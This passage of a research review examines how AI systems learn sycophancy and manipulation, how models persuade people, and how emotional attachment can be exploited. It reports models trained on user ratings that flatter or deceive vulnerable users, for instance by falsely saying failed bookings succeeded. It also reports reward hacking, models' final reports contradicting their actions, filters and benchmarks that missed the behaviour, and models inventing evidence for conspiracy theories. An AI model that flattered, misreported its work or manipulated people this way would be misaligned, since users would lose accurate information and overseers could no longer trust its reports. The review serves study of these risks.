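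Training on the judgments of paid raters carries a similar risk, because a reply can mislead or flatter them too. But Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a model generally has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their ratings can learn different tricks for different people.

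### Flattering two users in a hundred

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to assess their business plans. Everyone rates an honest assessment 7 out of 10. Flattery annoys 98 of them, who rate it 4, but the other two are easily swayed and rate it 10.

| Policy | Rating from the 98 | Rating from the 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest with everyone | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Flatters everyone | 4 | 10 | 4.12 |
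| Flatters only the 2 | 7 | 10 | 7.06 |

The third policy scores highest, though only by 0.06 points. Training can still produce it, because training works on individual conversations and doesn't depend on a noticeable change in the overall average. If the developer keeps the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to imitate, six out of 100 remain. If the model happens to flatter the two susceptible users, those two conversations will make up a third of the examples.

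The model also has to recognise susceptible users. With these numbers, flattery gains three points if the user is susceptible and loses three if not, so it gains points on average whenever the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. A model with weak clues will therefore flatter some people by mistake and miss others.

Suppose an expert checks the assistant's work and scores honest assessments 9 out of 10 for quality and flattering ones 2. Moving from the first policy to the third lowers the average score from 9.00 to 8.86, a drop that is easy to dismiss as noise. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing no flattery. If the developer instead uses a fixed set of test questions and none resembles what a susceptible user would write, the score will not change.

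### When training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which approval training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The paper studies agreement with a user's false belief. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically maximise reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

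For example, suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and agreeing replies earn one unit more reward than corrections. The model will agree about 40% of the time at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2.

When training is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies get higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Stronger training gives more weight to extreme rewards, so a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if the typical agreeing reply scores worse than the typical correcting one. The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed with false beliefs before training. A model that agrees with a false belief 0.1% of the time would still do so less than 0.3% of the time after one round of training at β = 1. But developers often retrain models repeatedly, and if the reward gap stayed the same, seven rounds would raise the rate above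 50%.

In this account, training amplifies the bias of raters, who prefer to hear that they, or the users they stand in for, are right. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards commonly favoured agreement, and that this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they examined. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. The penalty would not remove any sycophancy the model already had before this training.

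### An early test with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback would lead a model to manipulate people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers retrained the model, treating the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

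| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | To say the booking succeeded, or to steer the user away from it |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the bad consequences |
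| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because with this method new behaviour can arise only from random variation in the model's replies, and the original model had behaved well in most of the settings.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy because many real people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues reran the therapy experiment with a mix of users, as few as 2% of whom rewarded harmful validation. The model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

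The researchers had made vulnerable users easy to spot by giving the model profiles that described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. They then tried other cues, this time with half the users vulnerable. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, all users began identically and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others, the kind of error one would expect when the clues are weak.

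The same harms emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so they are not unique to Llama. But these models are all small and old by current standards, and no real people took part. Some set-ups were also contrived. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took up a risky habit had a good experience and rated the chatbot higher afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

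They give two reasons to take the result seriously even though it comes from a simulation. First, the effect requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. Second, a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which involved people, found that approval training can make models better at convincing human evaluators of wrong answers to factual and coding questions. A later paper, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), examines an intentional version of the problem, in which users exploit the feedback channel to plant information in a model that serves everyone.

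### Fixes that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was worse at catching this. The experiment's design may have contributed to this result, since the tool's error message included an instruction not to suggest the booking. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations,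 but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, as in the business plan example, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy conversations much safer, so the tests would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them. A language model could identify the more blatant cases by reviewing the training conversations, but usually only the developer can see those.

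Rewards that don't depend on human judgment can be flawed too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes exercises that trained the model to operate a computer. Some showed a login screen but supplied no password, and so rewarded the model for guessing one. When Anthropic audited these exercises, it found that about half either encouraged cheating or made it easy, and it withdrew them from future training until it could improve them.

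Anthropic also counts how often a model's final report contradicts what it did, which is the closest equivalent to the false booking. On the same set of training tasks, this happened in 0.18% of attempts by Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% of attempts by the older Claude Opus 4.6. The count includes only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Still, the newer model's lower rate suggests that developers can reduce this kind of deception when they look for it.

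### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

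OpenAI had combined several changes in this update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. This fits the incentive argument well, but OpenAI didn't report an experiment that isolated the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the shift it caused.

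OpenAI had also tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The release process had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' positive response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

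The trial with users was a poor check on this problem because, like the new reward, it relied largely on users' approval. If users give flattery a thumbs-up in training, they will probably do the same in a trial, and the model will look better for having learned to flatter. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the replies against a standard other than their own satisfaction.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help with flattery that users enjoy at first but later regret. But long-term satisfaction is still judged by users the model has influenced, and the model has longer to influence them. Williams and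 colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect the problem to grow as methods improve.

Unlike the business plan example, the update was, by OpenAI's account, a general change in the model's personality, and people noticed it within days. OpenAI reports no sign that the model singled out susceptible users, which would have been much harder to detect.

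### What sycophantic advice does to people

The incentive argument rests on the assumption that people reward flattery even when it misleads them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done, then tested this assumption in three experiments with 2,405 participants.

Across three sets of prompts, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Another set described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took an explicit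 position. Most models took no explicit position in the majority of their replies, so the share of all the harmful actions that they endorsed was smaller.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot was about as sycophantic as leading commercial models, and the other was not.

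| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people knew far more about the situation than the chatbot did, but a single conversation still influenced them. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic ones.

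Participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and said they were more likely to return to it. Many called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore reward replies that made people less willing to apologise. These ratings provide the human evidence that the simulated experiment lacked, although Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on them.

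The effects persisted after the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and they conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. When most people respond to mild flattery, a model can earn reward by flattering everyone, without singling out two users in a hundred.

The experiments have no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues say participants often took attempts at neutral replies as approval. All participants were in the United States. Apart from the letters, the results concern what people said they would do, and someone who feels vindicated after a chat may still apologise later.

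### How current models score

Sycophancy has fallen since the GPT-4o update, at least on developers' own measures. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a third-party listing of test results where lower scores are better, shows 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of its 2025 successor, GPT-5, and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons at length.

In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to study conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Its report, as quoted by Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In conversations on these two topics, the model often gets only one side of the story and has few facts to check, so there is little to keep it from agreeing. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice about relationships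 affects people's judgement.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A developer that penalises agreement too heavily may get a model that discourages people who have good ideas, which is no more honest than flattery.

These figures come from different tests with different definitions, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking one company's models against another's. They are also averages, so a model with a sycophancy rate of 4% might flatter everyone occasionally or flatter the same few people nearly every time. The second would be much worse for those people.

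### Whether a model without intentions can manipulate

Some people object that a language model can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. On this view, GPT-4o was a faulty product, and calling it manipulative is a figure of speech.

Carroll and colleagues define intent by a system's behaviour, which avoids the question of whether machines have minds. Some of the evidence from Williams and colleagues fits this definition. When they gave a trained model two versions of the same user that differed only in character traits, it encouraged harm in the vulnerable version. They also let the model write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included a plan to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit. But such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, and Williams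 and colleagues draw no firm conclusions about intent from it.

The experiment with favourite colours gives the objection more support. A model that encourages gambling in people who like red may have learned only that red goes with a certain kind of reply. It need not foresee how anyone will react, so it might not count as intending to manipulate under a test that requires foresight. Approval training can evidently produce behaviour that looks strategic without any planning by the model. Knowing whether a model plans helps predict what it will do in a new situation, where a planner could invent a new tactic but a learned association might stop working. A misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, might also manipulate people to achieve those goals.

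Intent matters less to the person being manipulated. The training selected the model's words for their effect on ratings, whether or not they gave the user any reason to believe them, which is very close to what Klenk calls careless influence. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative outputs doesn't require intent. The people who choose the reward also have intentions of their own. Before April 2025, a developer could perhaps say it hadn't expected training on thumbs-up clicks to produce a model that flatters users, but it can't use that excuse now.

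## How AI agents change beliefs

An adviser with a hidden objective can strongly influence people without lying, by choosing what they find out. Economists have calculated how strong this influence can be when the audience is perfectly rational. Experiments with tens of thousands of people show that language models persuade mostly through the number of factual claims they make, whether or not the claims are true.

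### Selling by selection

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but has to report the results in full. Even if the judge is rational and knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction, the prosecutor can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty.

To apply the same numbers to the savings assistant, suppose Fund A suits 30% of users, and a user buys it if they think there is at least a 50% chance that it suits them. Without advice, users put the chance at 30%, so nobody buys. If an honest assistant checks everyone's circumstances and recommends the fund only to those it suits, 30% of users buy it.

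The assistant can sell more by checking less. Say it uses a short questionnaire that every suitable user passes, but that three in seven of the unsuitable users pass too. It reports each result truthfully and recommends the fund to everyone who passes. Out of 1,000 users:

- All 300 suitable users pass.
- Of the 700 unsuitable users, 3/7 pass, which is another 300.
- The fund therefore suits 300 of the 600 who pass. Each of them now puts the chance at 50% and buys.

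In symbols, if q is the share of unsuitable users who get a recommendation, then

P(suits | recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This stays at or above 0.5 only if q is no more than 3/7, so a less demanding questionnaire would sell nothing. The limit is 60% because a rational audience's beliefs after the advice must average out to what they believed before it. Here 60% of users end up at 50% and the other 40% at zero, which averages 30%.

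These users know that the operator designed the questionnaire to sell the fund, but they buy anyway because an even chance that it suits them is good enough. On average, the advice doesn't help users. Without it, nobody buys, which is the right decision for 700 of them. With the questionnaire, 300 people rightly buy, 400 rightly don't, and 300 buy a fund that doesn't suit them, so 700 still decide correctly. The assistant makes twice as many sales as it would with honest advice.

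### What concealment adds

Those users are no worse off, because they know how the assistant chooses whom to advise. But if they wrongly believed that it recommends Fund A only to people the fund suits, a recommendation would make them certain that it suits them, and the assistant could sell the fund to everyone.

| Who gets a recommendation, out of 1,000 users | Buyers who know the rule | Buyers who think the assistant is honest | Unsuitable users among those who think it is honest and buy |
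| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the 300 suitable users | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| The 300, and 3/7 of the rest | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Everyone | 0 | 1,000 | 700 |

Recommending the fund to everyone works only if users don't know the assistant does this, since a recommendation that everybody gets carries no information. Mild suspicion doesn't protect users. A user who assumes that the assistant misleads a third of the customers the fund doesn't suit will still buy, because a third is below the threshold of 3/7.

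Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience can see how the persuader gathered the evidence. They think this is reasonable where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register the design of a drug trial in advance. Kamenica (2019) adds that the outcome is the same if the persuader reveals only some of the verifiable results, as long as the persuader first chose publicly how much to learn.

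Users of an assistant with a private system prompt don't know this. If the operator had to publish its rule and users understood it, the operator could sell to at most 600 users instead of 1,000. That is still twice as many as with honest advice, but 400 fewer people would end up with the wrong fund.

The calculation shows how selection can affect someone who reasons perfectly. Few users update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, and the calculation leaves out how a conversation might affect those who don't.

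### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of how AI agents change beliefs is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. They could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

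Conversations shifted opinion by an average of roughly nine points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what increased the effect.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
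| Picking replies by predicted persuasiveness, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Picking replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open-source models | 0.3 (not significant) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the gap between them came from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text. This gap was larger than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

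Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This resembles training on users' approval, except that the researchers deliberately chose belief change as the score. The method raised the effect of a small Llama model from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with modest resources could build a persuasive agent this way and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That seems right, although the scoring model in this case was a commercial one.

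The instructions covered eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and drawing out their views before arguing. The plainest strategy, giving lots of facts and evidence, worked best. Appealing to moral values and drawing out people's views both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Sabour and colleagues' list of psychological tactics had no detectable effect on how often people shifted towards harmful options.

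Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% among models that had been through a developer's own training. But an instruction to use facts also changes the length and tone of a reply, so these figures can't establish that the claims themselves caused the added persuasion.

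*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. The models shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models wrote 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

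The researchers then made a model write at human length and speed. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it became no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching and practised against the AI. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood. This suggests that the models' advantage came from supplying more material rather than from being more charming, although the experiment changed length, speed and claims together and so can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

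### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive one.

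In the most persuasive conditions, opinion shifted by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models in these conditions made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the models averaged about six claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people are persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to make many claims runs out of true ones.

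In the 2026 study, the share of a model's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that it had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. An operator therefore gains little by telling an assistant to lie, but also has little reason to fear that users will notice errors that favour the operator.

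### The dispute over personal data

Studies disagree about how much more persuasive AI becomes when it tailors messages to individuals. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) describes a common fear, the possibility of a "manipulation machine" that targets people's individual vulnerabilities without human input. This fear looks exaggerated given the large British experiments, where tailoring added 0.4 points of persuasion, but other studies have found much bigger effects.

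*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4 did not clearly differ from a human in persuasiveness. Human opponents who received the same information did not become more persuasive.

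*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) also found that personalisation works, in studies with 1,788 people. ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals to suit particular personalities or moral values. Extraverted people preferred an iPhone advert written for extraverts, but agreeable people did not prefer adverts written for them. In one study, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone after seeing the extraverted advert. In a stricter test, where each person saw only one version, the researchers found no significant effect on willingness to pay.

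However, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write short political messages for each participant. Messages tailored to the participant's real characteristics shifted opinion by 4.8 points, generic messages by 6.2, and messages tailored to the wrong characteristics by 3.1. The difference between the tailored and generic messages was not significant. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

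Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had unsurprisingly found no advantage from personalisation, because they had used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological profiles. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts called this objection puzzling. They said that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can get this information. They added that they had measured changes in attitude, which several of the studies cited against them had not. But they agreed that their result doesn't show that personalisation can't work.

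The type of data can't be the whole explanation, because Salvi and colleagues found their large effect using similar demographic facts. Differences in study design probably matter more.

One difference between the studies is what they compared matched messages with. Most of Matz and colleagues' studies compared a message that matched the reader with one that didn't, though their last study used generic adverts as the comparison. Hackenburg and Margetts found that a badly matched message was only half as persuasive as a generic one, so a well-matched message could easily beat it and still be no better than the generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, also found that badly matched messages did worse than generic ones. Correct personalisation raised donations in one of its studies but not in another.

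They also mostly asked people how persuasive a message was, but someone can think an advert is well suited to them without changing their mind about the product.

The debates differed from the British experiments in two other ways. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't persuade people by presenting many facts, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more. The researchers also assigned participants a side at random, so what participants wrote revealed little about their own views. In the British experiments, people discussed their real opinions, and even a model without a profile could respond to what they told it. The 0.4 points may therefore measure only what a profile adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal. Nobody has tested these explanations by varying one feature at a time.

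Chance may have contributed too. The 81% increase has a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was barely statistically significant.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, suggests asking which methods of personalisation work best instead of whether personalisation works at all. This makes sense, since an agent with personal data can always fall back on a generic argument. The evidence so far suggests that a basic profile adds little to the persuasive effect of a long, fact-filled political conversation. We know much less about an assistant that can draw on months of someone's private conversations, because none of these experiments tested one.

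### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If people can't tell true claims from false ones during a conversation, a model might persuade them of falsehoods as easily as truths. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who was already fairly convinced either way. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

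The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the fourth compared four newer models. The instructions in these three experiments explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
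| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories.

On average, the models were not consistently more persuasive when arguing against a conspiracy theory than when arguing for one. In the first two experiments, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, as the standard version argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Among the newer models, Gemini changed people's beliefs more when arguing against a theory, while Claude and Grok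 changed them slightly more when arguing for one.

GPT-4o was more likely to change people's minds by a large amount when it argued against a theory than when it argued for one. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. GPT-4o persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and persuaded a smaller number to mostly abandon one.

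The newer models generally had larger effects than GPT-4o. They also wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for standard GPT-4o, which fits the finding that more text is more persuasive. But the experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough.

Costello and colleagues did not include a separate group that had an unrelated conversation, relying instead on earlier research in which such conversations produced essentially no change. The results also apply only to people who were undecided, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could convert a firm sceptic.

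People differed a lot in how far a model could shift their beliefs. The beliefs of people who trusted AI more shifted further in both directions, while those of frequent AI users shifted less. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

### Trust in the model that misleads

In the first experiment, participants' trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a model argued for the conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after it argued against it. The difference was similar in the second experiment but fell just short of significance. In both experiments, participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and considered it more collaborative but no more biased.

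The difference in trust is small, but one might have expected a model that invents evidence to lose trust. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model arguing for the theory seemed friendlier because people had picked theories they half believed, so it agreed with them while the other model challenged them. The same preference for agreement makes sycophantic models popular. One sentence in the paper, on ratings pooled from all four experiments, gives the advantage to the model that argued against the theory, but it conflicts with the abstract and discussion and may be a mistake.

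The researchers also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about the theory, before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to share posts that supported it. Arguments for a theory had much less effect on sharing, even when they came from models that had changed people's beliefs. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

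### Correcting the false beliefs

After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI may have used false information. A new instance of GPT-4o with the full transcript then rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the misleading conversation. In the second, it ended 3.2 points lower.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were ideal. The correction came immediately, addressed exactly what the participant had heard, and included an admission that the earlier model had probably misled them. A savings user who has been talking to a manipulative assistant gets no such admission, so they would have to suspect something themselves and then find someone who could go through the conversation with them.

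### Telling the model to be accurate

The accuracy instruction in the third experiment cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds, while the effect of arguing against one stayed about the same. The reduction had two causes. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was meant to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard version without the instruction.

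The instruction couldn't remove the effect entirely, because a model can mislead with true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. The model picks suggestive facts, leaves out context, or puts true claims side by side so that they imply something false. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

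An operator with a hidden objective writes the system prompt and can leave out any instruction to be accurate, so the developer has to provide the protection. GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible. It was instructed to promote the theories and allowed to invent evidence, but it tried to promote them in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points on average, and only 3.6% of its claims were false.

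Claude, Gemini and Grok went along with the instructions in 88% to 97% of conversations, so models evidently don't resist them automatically. Resistance also doesn't extend to every kind of steering, since GPT-5.2 was among the models that promoted sponsored books in the online bookshop. A model can object to a conspiracy theory because it is false, but a sponsored book may be perfectly good.

### How long the changes last

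An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), studied how AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories. Much less is known about how long people keep false beliefs that a model has given them. Before the session ended, Costello and colleagues had to correct everyone they had misled, so their experiments couldn't measure this.

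The best evidence on how long these effects last comes from political persuasion. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 of the participants rated the same issues again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

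Most of the change fades within a year, though not all of it. Fading helps less when a person has already acted. In another part of the 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised donations by 14.7 pence per person more than the fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity still had the money. Similarly, a user who buys Fund A on the day of the conversation has already invested the money, even if their enthusiasm fades by spring.

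An assistant can also repeat the conversation. If each monthly conversation shifted a user's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remained a month later, the shift just after each conversation would level off at about 17 points. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first. Later ones might have less effect if people tire of the arguments, or more if people come to trust an assistant they use every day and question it less.

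## How AI agents use emotion and attachment

AI agents can also influence people through their feelings, including their feelings about the agent. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companionship apps.

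### From disclosure to a suggestion

Suppose the savings user mentions that her husband died in the spring. The assistant asks how she has been coping, and her answer suggests she is lonely and misses having someone to make decisions with. The assistant then replies warmly, uses her husband's name and tells her she can talk to it at any time. A kind human adviser might do all of this. The manipulation begins when the assistant ties its warmth to something the operator wants, for example by saying it would worry about her less if her money were in Fund A. Refusing could then feel like disappointing a friend. An app that earns money from the time people spend on it could instead tie its warmth to continued use, by sounding hurt whenever she leaves.

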